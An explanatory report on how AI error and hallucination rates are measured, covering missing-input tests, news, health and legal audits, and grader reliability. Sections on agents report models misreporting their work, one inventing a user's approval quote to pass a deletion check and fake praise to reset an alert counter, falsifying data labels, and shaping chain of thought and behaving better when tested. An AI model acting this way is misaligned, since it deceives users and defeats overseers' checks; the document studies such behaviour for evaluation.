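A grader who checks a citation has to read the cited page and decide how much of the sentence it supports. Testers can avoid this by asking about a source that isn't there. Suppose a tester writes "Summarise the attached inspection report on the Golden Gate Bridge" but attaches nothing. The chatbot passes if it points out that the file is missing. If it describes rust on the south tower instead, it has invented the report's contents, and the grader can see this without knowing anything about the bridge. Testers can also remove an image, a search tool or the output of a program.

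### What a missing source can show

Tests in which the source is missing give clearer results than tests that compare an answer with its source, because nobody has to decide whether an inference from the source was reasonable. In FACTS Grounding, which makes that comparison, the judges had to look for unsupported claims in long answers about long documents, and often missed them.

Some responses are still hard to grade. "Inspection reports on bridges usually cover corrosion" is a general statement, but a hurried user might read it as a summary of the missing report. A response can also state a true fact and still fail, as when a chatbot gives the bridge's correct opening date but attributes it to the missing report.

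If the file is missing from every prompt in a test, a chatbot that always says the file is missing will get a perfect score, much as a model can avoid giving false answers to factual questions by never answering. A good test therefore includes some prompts with the file attached.

These tests don't measure how accurately a model reports sources it has been given. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models overgeneralised medical abstracts they had been given, and a model that detects every missing file could still make the same mistake.

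The failure rate also applies only to requests in which something is missing. If one request in 200 refers to a file that failed to upload, and the model invents the file's contents in 8 per cent of those cases, users will get invented contents in 4 of every 10,000 requests.

### Anthropic's tests of input hallucinations

Anthropic calls this kind of failure an input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the term covers a model claiming to have tools it was not given and inventing the content of missing inputs. A model passes the test if it does neither.

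Anthropic uses a separate set of prompts for each fault. Prompts in the first set require a tool the model doesn't have, as when a user tells a chatbot without email access to check an inbox. Prompts in the second refer to missing context, such as an attachment that isn't there. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives the results for two models.

| Model | Passed, unavailable tool | Passed, missing context |
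|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

Opus 4.7 therefore failed on 10.5 per cent of the prompts about tools and 8.2 per cent of those about missing context. If each set had 500 prompts, chance could easily explain the two-point gap between the models on missing context, but would be less likely to explain the larger gap on tools.

The article wrongly describes these figures as "hallucination rates around 90 percent", although it also treats the higher score as better. It then calls them similar to OpenAI's rates of 5.8 and 10.9 per cent for GPT-5.2. Even the correct failure rates would be hard to compare with OpenAI's, which measure false information in answers to ordinary prompts.

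Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates inputs less often than previous models and less often falsely claims to have completed a task. It gives no percentages for these comparisons.

These findings come from a broad audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour. In about 4,100 sessions, one language model probed it in simulated situations and another scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit can show that one model did better than another in the same situations, but its scores can't be added to the series of pass rates for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, because many of the situations have nothing to do with missing files.

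### OpenAI's broken search tool

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 included tests with missing images and broken tools. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a similar test, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

OpenAI added these failure rates to the card in late September 2026.

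| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | about 5%* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

*Results at the maximum reasoning setting. The figure with an asterisk follows from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.*

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is 49 times Astra's in the table, but the ratio was 10 in the original card of 3 September. OpenAI updated the test on 22 September, so the two ratios probably come from different versions of the test. A ratio of 10 means Astra's failure rate on the first version was at most 10 per cent.

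The 77.8 per cent includes both answers with invented search results and correct answers from memory that don't mention the broken tool. Users may assume that an answer from memory is up to date, which matters if they asked about this week's bridge toll but hardly at all if they asked what year the bridge opened.

Astra also did well when OpenAI gave it a time limit instead of the maximum reasoning setting. With limits ranging from four minutes to a year of simulated time, it failed on 2.5 to 3.3 per cent of the tasks.

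### Agents that misreport their own work

The same idea applies to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by editing files, running programs or using websites. When an agent finishes, it usually tells the user what it did. If it reports the result of a test it never ran, it has invented a source, much as a chatbot does when it summarises a missing attachment. The software around the agent normally logs each action and its result, so a grader can use the log as the source and check the agent's final message against it.

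Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the date field on a booking form. The log shows that the agent edited the form and ran 40 tests, of which 38 passed.

| Claim in the final message | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed the date field." | The agent edited the field. | Supported |
| "All 40 tests passed." | Two tests failed. | Contradicted |
| "I also checked the form on a phone." | The agent did no such check. | Contradicted |
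| "Customers will find the form easier to use." | Nothing about customers. | Unsupported |

The claim about the phone shows how a log differs from a news article. An article that doesn't mention an event leaves open whether it happened, but a complete log records everything the agent did, so a missing entry means that the agent didn't do it. This works only if the log is complete, so if the agent passes part of the job to other agents, the grader needs their logs too.

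A log can't prove that the work is good. If the tests are badly written, the claim "all tests passed" can match the log even though the form is broken, just as a summary can faithfully repeat a magazine's wrong date.

OpenAI's coding deception test looks for misleading final messages after programming tasks. These include false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, ran a check or is still working in the background. In the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum reasoning setting misreported its work four times as often as Astra. That ratio alone shows only that Astra's rate was at most 25 per cent. OpenAI later described Astra's rate on the updated test as very low.

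OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonest reports, and it does not expect the same rates in ordinary use. It ran the coding test and the broken-search test without the standard instructions it includes in its products to discourage such behaviour.

A simulation based on 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's staff comes closer to everyday work. A monitoring model flagged minor or moderate misbehaviour in 13.6 per cent of the tasks with Astra and 19.5 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover many faults besides false reports. But OpenAI says deception and concealed uncertainty were among the faults that became less common.

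Anthropic measured how often its models gave false reports of their work on training tasks. A classifier flagged attempts in which the final report contradicted what the model had done. On tasks the models shared, it flagged 0.59 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The figures cover all of training, including versions of each model that Anthropic never released.

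Some of the false reports that Anthropic found in its own use of Fable 5.1 were about what the user had said. In one case, the agent needed the user's explicit approval before it could delete something. It made up a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please", and this satisfied the check. In another case, Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It invented both a user's name and a message from that user, "well done Claude!", and reset the count to zero.

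Anthropic's monitoring found that such cases were rare, with the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses and showing erratic behaviour like the imaginary praise in fewer than 0.001 per cent. But an invented approval can do more damage than an invented date, because other software may act on it before anyone reads the log.

### Mistake or deception?

Anthropic's classifier has a category called "lying about its own work", and OpenAI has a test called "coding deception". Both measure whether the model's report is false or misleading, which is easier to establish than whether the model meant to mislead. Suppose two agents each claim in 2 of 100 tasks that failed tests had passed. They would have the same error rate even if one lost track of the results in a long session and the other saw the failures but reported success to make the job look finished.

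The log can rule out some explanations. If the test program crashed and printed "passed" by mistake, the agent reported what it saw. If the log shows two failures just before the final message, the agent had the right information but may have misread it.

The direction of the errors is another clue. An agent that simply misreads results should sometimes report a success as a failure. If nearly all its errors make its work look better, misreading is a poor explanation. But an agent with no plan to deceive can also show this pattern if graders often rewarded confident reports of success during training.

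A follow-up question can also help show whether an agent still had the information. If it claims that no tests failed and straight after correctly answers "Which tests failed?", it did. A mistake is more plausible if the agent corrects itself than if it repeats the false claim.

Researchers can also change the stakes of a task and see whether the false reports change. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts explaining how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases.

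Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so Astra's false labels depended on what it had been told about the consequences. This is some evidence that the false labels weren't random slips, although a warning about bad data could also make a model more careful. Astra's replies to some follow-up questions are stronger evidence, because it repeated false claims to a human or held back corrections.

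The most direct evidence would be in the model's reasoning. Models such as Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer. If it included "Two tests failed, but I'll say they passed", the false report would be hard to explain as a mistake. The absence of such a sentence proves much less, especially for Astra, which controls what it writes there better than earlier models did. When OpenAI asked it a question about an American official and told it to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In a broader test using chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed instructions about their content 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

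Researchers with access to a model's weights can study the activity inside its network as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic reports that such analysis found "knowing fabrication" in Mythos 5.1, as it had in earlier models. Outside researchers usually can't repeat this work on commercial models because the companies don't release the weights.

Low failure rates may also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may be more honest in it than in ordinary use. Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. For this reason, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further,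 as its author cannot rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour.

The simulation with OpenAI's staff tasks offers a partial check. After OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same reduction as in the full set. But the exclusion covers only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra can keep things out of its written reasoning.

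## Reviews by journalists and other specialists

Journalists, doctors and lawyers who review AI answers judge how much a false claim matters to a reader. An agent's log can be used to prove that its claim is false, but not to make this judgement. The reviewers also notice when an answer leaves out something the reader needs to know or is unfair to a source.

A BBC journalist reviewed an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after more than 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited says the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. An automated grader could detect the wrong order of events, but the journalist also said that the mistake was unfair to the police and would lead to an editorial complaint.

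The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, none of which mentioned the two constitutional changes that let him stay in office. A grader who compared the answer only with those pages would find nothing missing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment as evidence that he had. The broadcaster's reviewer recognised the programme and objected that Gemini was spreading false information under Radio France's name.

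### The EBU and BBC study

These examples come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit of 38 error categories. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from audience searches. The broadcasters began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own sources where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks.

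In all, 271 journalists evaluated 2,709 responses to the core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each response on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain) and context. The options for each criterion were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each response by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it.

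The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of both levels of severity. Project teams then checked that every significant issue was backed by evidence and correctly classified. This check would remove false alarms more reliably than it would find errors the journalists had missed. The methodology doesn't describe any test of how often two journalists would independently give the same response the same rating. Some smaller studies do report agreement between raters. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, three investigators scored chatbot texts on appendicitis without knowing which chatbot had written them, and their reliability ranged from 0.72 to 0.81.

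The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of responses, and an issue of some kind in 81 per cent.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy* | Direct quotes* | Context* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
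| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

*Share of responses with a significant issue. Columns with an asterisk are calculated from the published counts. The column on quotes covers only responses that contained a direct quote.*

The study's published figure for accuracy is 20 per cent, because it combines factual accuracy with the accuracy of quotes.

### How Gemini affects the total

The averages do not represent any of the four assistants well, because Gemini's results were much worse than the others'. Gemini produced a quarter of the responses but had 483 of the 848 significant sourcing issues, or 57 per cent. Without Gemini, the share of responses with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31 to 18 per cent, and the share with a significant issue of any kind falls from 45 to about 34 per cent.

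Gemini also had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies, at 14 per cent. Most of its sourcing problems had little to do with whether its statements were true. It gave no link to any specific page in 42 per cent of its responses, which the study counted as a significant sourcing issue. In 54 per cent, it made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" without a link to RTVE. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of responses.

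The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the false attributions. The EBU suggests that Gemini, when asked for a broadcaster's sources, may have named the broadcaster without using its articles. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster's sources might see fewer false attributions, but they could still get answers without links.

In the title of its 2025 press release about the study, the EBU claims that AI assistants misrepresent the news 45 per cent of the time. This overstates the result, because the 45 per cent includes answers with no links and answers with too little context, which may not misrepresent any article. Journalists who found a significant inaccuracy also recorded whether the assistant had inaccurately reproduced their own organisation's content while citing it. They said yes for 288 responses, or about 11 per cent of the total. This narrower figure excludes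 distortions of other publishers' work, and the journalists recorded altered quotes separately.

### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a first study on its own, using responses from December 2024. Owen (2025) reports that the BBC journalists who reviewed the answers were experts in the topics of the questions. They found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers and at least some issues in 91 per cent. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, 19 per cent of answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13 per cent of the quotes attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from those articles.

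A fair comparison with the second study has to use the BBC's results alone, because the other broadcasters took part only once.

| Significant issues, BBC responses only | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

*Based on 362 responses in the first study and 237 in the second.*

With samples of this size, the fall from 51 to 37 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems could be. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

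The two studies also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. The organisers of the second study had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which are harder for assistants. That would make the second study easier. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first study and free versions in the second. The BBC's reviewers found fewer problems in the second study, but the comparison does not show how much of the change came from better models.

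The EBU and BBC do not appear to have published a third round of their research. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published that July, still used the October 2025 figures.

In January 2026, the Polish research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC) presented a replication that put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of answers contained at least one significant error, 27 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 19 per cent had serious inaccuracies, which is very close to the international results.

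The agreement is weaker than it looks. PBC's table gives no sourcing percentage for Gemini, only the words "no sources". The Polish sourcing figure of 27 per cent matches the average of ChatGPT's 38 per cent and Perplexity's 17, so it appears to leave Gemini out. The EBU and BBC would have counted an answer without sources as a significant issue. If none of Gemini's answers had sources, counting them that way would raise the Polish sourcing figure to about 52 per cent and the overall figure to about 60.

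PBC also tested different subjects. Of the answers on topics covered by national newspapers, 33 per cent contained a significant error, compared with 67 per cent for luxury women's magazines and 60 per cent for specialist magazines on subjects such as health, building and gardening. The overall error rate therefore depended on the mix of topics.

### News tests from 2026

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the largest of the newer studies. It covers 12,542 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. The company calls these responses "expert-judged", but language models graded them.

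In *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Forum AI says its staff asked specialists how they would assess an answer, turned the interviews into criteria, and had the specialists test these on real responses. Staff revised the criteria where the specialists disagreed, then adjusted the language models until their assessments matched the specialists' consensus 86 per cent of the time. Forum AI says it refers the hardest cases to a panel of people.

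Forum AI counted a response as inaccurate if it contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number, attribution or policy detail. About 30 per cent of responses were inaccurate. The rate was 9 per cent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok.

These errors vary greatly in seriousness. Gemini said that Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67 per cent, when the approved average increase was about 22 per cent. Other responses failed because a share price was off by a few dollars. An EBU reviewer might have marked such an error as "some issues", which would have kept it out of the 45 per cent.

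These rates are per response, so longer answers might explain part of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. In the Just Facts test, which used multiple-choice questions, the two were about equally accurate.

Forum AI reported that 90 per cent of answers about US elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. According to a Bloomberg story in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, nearly 36 per cent of all the election answers contained a factual error. So at least 54 per cent must have failed only because of a political lean or an unsuitable source, which depends much more on the judges' views than a wrong date does. One of Claude's factual errors also misrepresented a source. Claude attributed two quotes to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

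Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about claims that were already circulating, which concerned fake images, wars and supposed rifts in the royal family. It asked both before and after its journalists had published a fact check, and counted 39 major errors over five months. Before publication, a chatbot may find little online except the false claim. Afterwards, a search can find the correction, so a chatbot that repeats the claim has either missed the fact check or failed to use it.

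An error rate can't be calculated from a count of 39 errors without the number of answers tested, and it would apply only to questions about misinformation. Tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, are also limited to such questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots repeated false information doubled in a year, during which developers had given them web access and made them decline fewer questions. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later. Some of the increase in repeated false information could therefore come from questions that the chatbots would previously have declined.

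### Health answers

In the *BMJ Open* audit of health advice, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, and reviewers rated 124 of 250 answers (49.6 per cent) as problematic. The researchers put leading questions to consumer versions from February 2025. "Which herbs cure diabetes?", for example, assumes that some do, so a good answer has to reject the premise. The result applies to those versions and this kind of question, so it does not show that half of all health answers are problematic.

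Reviewers who look for danger to patients report lower rates than those who look for any problem. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of how older models answered patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic responses ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, but 5 per cent of Claude's responses and 13 per cent of Llama's and GPT-4o's were unsafe.

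Newer audits are small and usually cover one condition. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examines 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight answers, or 18 per cent, contained an inaccurate or misleading clinical statement, and none gave advice that the reviewers considered potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that is wrong in 20 per cent of its answers would still have about a 9 per cent chance of giving 11 without an error.

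In the rosacea study, the share of references that were fabricated ranged from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0 to 58.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions, so a fabrication rate for that model would reflect only a minority of its answers.

### Legal research and misgrounded answers

Lawyers need an AI answer to state the law correctly and to cite a case that supports what it says, because they may have to rely on that case in court. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University therefore scored correctness and citation support separately. They tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before answering, and assessed the answers by hand.

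An answer is incorrect if it contains false information, misgrounded if a source it cites for an important claim does not support that claim, and ungrounded if it gives no source for its important claims. Suppose a tenant in some state has 30 days to appeal an eviction, and someone asks a tool for the deadline.

| Answer | Cited case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Sets out the 30-day limit | Correct and grounded |
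| 30 days | Concerns a dispute about noise | Correct but misgrounded |
| 30 days | None | Correct but ungrounded |
| 60 days | Sets out the 30-day limit | Incorrect and misgrounded |
| 60 days | An overturned ruling that gave 60 days | Incorrect, although the case supports the claim |

Magesh and colleagues called an answer a hallucination if it was incorrect (contained a factual error) or misgrounded (misrepresented a source). They found that the legal research tools they tested hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases. Some of these answers may have stated the law correctly but misrepresented a source, so a lawyer would still have to find another authority for them.

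The last row shows why legal knowledge matters. A grader who read only the ruling would see that it supports the answer, but a lawyer would know, or find out by checking, that it has been overturned.

These rates are for tools from 2024, and some of the questions were deliberately difficult, such as those with a false premise. Harvey's LAB test covers much newer models, but it gives them the documents, so its results can't show whether legal search tools have become more reliable since the Stanford study.

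### What each rate can be generalised to

| Study | Questions | Products | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 30 common news questions | Free versions, mid-2025 | A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts, mostly on news and politics | Four chatbots, 2026 | Any verifiable factual error | About 30% |
| *BMJ Open* | Health questions that invited misinformation | Consumer versions, February 2025 | A problematic answer | 49.6% |
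| Wrist injury audit | 11 questions on one injury | Four chatbots, 2026 | An inaccurate or misleading clinical statement | 18% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research questions, some difficult | Specialist legal tools, 2024 | An incorrect or misgrounded answer | 17–33% |

The EBU and *BMJ Open* studies found similar rates by coincidence. The EBU and BBC did not consider difficulty when choosing questions, while the *BMJ Open* researchers deliberately chose questions likely to produce bad answers.

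The rate of significant issues varied with the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found such issues in 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 2,709 responses give a precise rate for the study's 30 questions, but another 30 could produce a noticeably different one.

Results also depend on the question format. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* reports that many of the six chatbots it tested correctly answered over 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. This is compatible with the 45 per cent figure in the EBU and BBC study, because a multiple-choice test doesn't check for missing links, altered quotes or a lack of context.

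The same answers can produce different error rates, depending on how serious a problem must be to count. Of the 2,709 responses, 81 per cent had some issue, 45 per cent had a significant one, and 17 per cent had a significant factual inaccuracy. Forum AI's 30 per cent doesn't correspond exactly to any of these figures, because it includes small factual errors but excludes problems with sources and context.

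All of these results are limited to the product versions tested. By the time the EBU published its study in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in free ChatGPT. The 45 per cent figure applies to four free assistants answering common questions about major news stories in mid-2025. Ordinary users at that time may still have had worse answers on some stories, because many of the broadcasters restored their blocks on AI companies after the test.

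## How often the graders are wrong

Language models graded most of the answers used to calculate the error rates cited so far. A grader can miss a false claim or flag a true one, and either mistake changes the published rate.

### Testing a grader against people

Researchers test a grader by having people label a set of answers, running the grader on the same answers and comparing the verdicts. Suppose people check 1,500 answers and find errors in 100 of them.

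| | People find an error | People find no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the answer | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Grader passes the answer | 20 | 1,330 | 1,350 |
| Total | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of right answers that it passes, here 1,330 out of 1,400, or 0.95. It wrongly flags the other 5 per cent of right answers, and these flags are called false alarms. Some papers count a right answer as the "positive" result, which swaps the two terms.

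The grader in the table agrees with people on 94 per cent of the answers, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 93 per cent. The two differ much more in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 87.5 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then:

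kappa = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

People flag 6.7 per cent of the answers in the table and the grader flags 10 per cent. If they flagged answers independently, they would agree on 84.7 per cent of them. They actually agree on 94 per cent, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), or 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

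### When the people disagree

These measures treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark unsupported parts of summaries. When they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose sharply after they discussed their differences, although they didn't have to reach a consensus.

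Bao and colleagues used two labels for borderline cases. "Questionable" means that the verdict depends on whom you ask, and "benign" means that the source doesn't support the addition but a reader would accept it. The remaining errors are "unwanted". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 49 per cent of its summaries. Including questionable cases raises the figure to 62 per cent, and adding benign ones raises it to 84 per cent. The model ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted errors were counted and joint seventh when all three kinds were.

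Some researchers leave disputed cases out. Malin and colleagues let human graders abstain when they were unsure, and excluded those answers from the comparison with automatic measures. This avoids treating a guess as the truth, but it can make an automatic grader look more reliable than it will be in use, where nobody removes the hard cases first. An evaluation is more informative if it reports the grader's results with and without the disputed cases, along with how often people agree with each other.

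A grader also needs a rule for unclear cases. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, has its grader choose the verdict less favorable to the claim when it cannot decide between two. This rule makes the verdicts more consistent, but it counts some doubtful claims as failures.

### What the tests found

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten sets of claims that people had checked against documents. GPT-4 achieved a balanced accuracy of 75.3 per cent, and the best MiniCheck model 74.7 per cent at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4's results ranged from 59 per cent on answers to experts' questions to 88 per cent on another set, so the average is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular task.

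Some of the graders' apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 collections, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact. In 344 of the examples, a language model disagreed with the human label and other model checks found its reasoning sound. People then reviewed these 344 and decided that the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

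After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine graders. But the procedure favours language models, because people reviewed only labels that a model had disputed. Any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

FaithBench contains much harder cases. Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries had often divided automatic graders, then tested a dozen graders on 660 summaries. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58 per cent. HHEM-2.1, the classifier behind Vectara's old leaderboard, scored 56 per cent. These results are close to chance partly because of how the articles were chosen, since at least one grader must be wrong whenever two disagree. They don't show that HHEM was wrong about nearly half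 of ordinary summaries.

GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on FaithBench with a plain prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 79.5 per cent and o3-mini scored 84.0 per cent when FaithJudge added annotated examples to the prompt. The improvement is large, but the method works only for articles that people have already annotated.

Newer models have done fairly well as graders on a different task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short lists of facts into sentences, which people and graders then rated from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the lists. The researchers refined the graders' prompt on 540 sentences and tested it on 108 new ones.

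| Grader | Same rating as people | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Weighted kappa, new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.6% | 89.4% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high reasoning) | 66.7% | 88.7% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 88.3% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 54.8% | 80.9% | 0.56 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the new sentences. The researchers had used DeepSeek to refine the prompt, so its result on the first set was probably too high. A fair test needs answers that weren't used to write the prompt.

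Short answers are much easier to grade. Checking whether a response contains the name "Joseph Strauss", for example, requires little judgement. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model and a human annotator agreed on 98 to 100 per cent of responses, depending on the type of question. This does not show how well the same model would grade a biography of Strauss.

### OpenAI's 75 per cent

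OpenAI measured GPT-5's error rates with a grader that checked open-ended claims against the web. The grader agreed with people on 75 per cent of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, which it took as a reason to trust the grader.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since a person may give up on an obscure date before a program with a search tool does. In Seo and colleagues' review, too, people decided more often that the label was wrong than that the model was. But inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both sides missed. OpenAI also doesn't say who inspected the disagreements, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict came from the grader.

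The 75 per cent agreement is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The grader found errors in 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If the human reviewers checked a random sample of the model's claims, rejecting every one of the grader's flags would explain only 4.5 of the 25 points of disagreement. The reviewers would also have to have found errors in another 20.5 per cent of claims, where the grader found none. They would then have flagged far more claims than the grader did, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account unless most of the reviewers' flags were mistaken.

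The sample probably contained more flagged claims than ordinary answers do, or the people had more than two verdicts to choose from. Either way, the 75 per cent figure alone is not enough to work out the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

### When the grader already knows the answer

A grader that compares a claim with a source should ignore outside knowledge. If a magazine article wrongly dates the Golden Gate Bridge to 1936, a grader that relies on the correct year, 1937, might mark "according to the article, the bridge dates from 1937" as supported. It might also reject "according to the article, the bridge dates from 1936", although that claim matches the article.

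In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 language models to grade against the false ones. Half the answers being graded matched the false reference, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Grader | Correct reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
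| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

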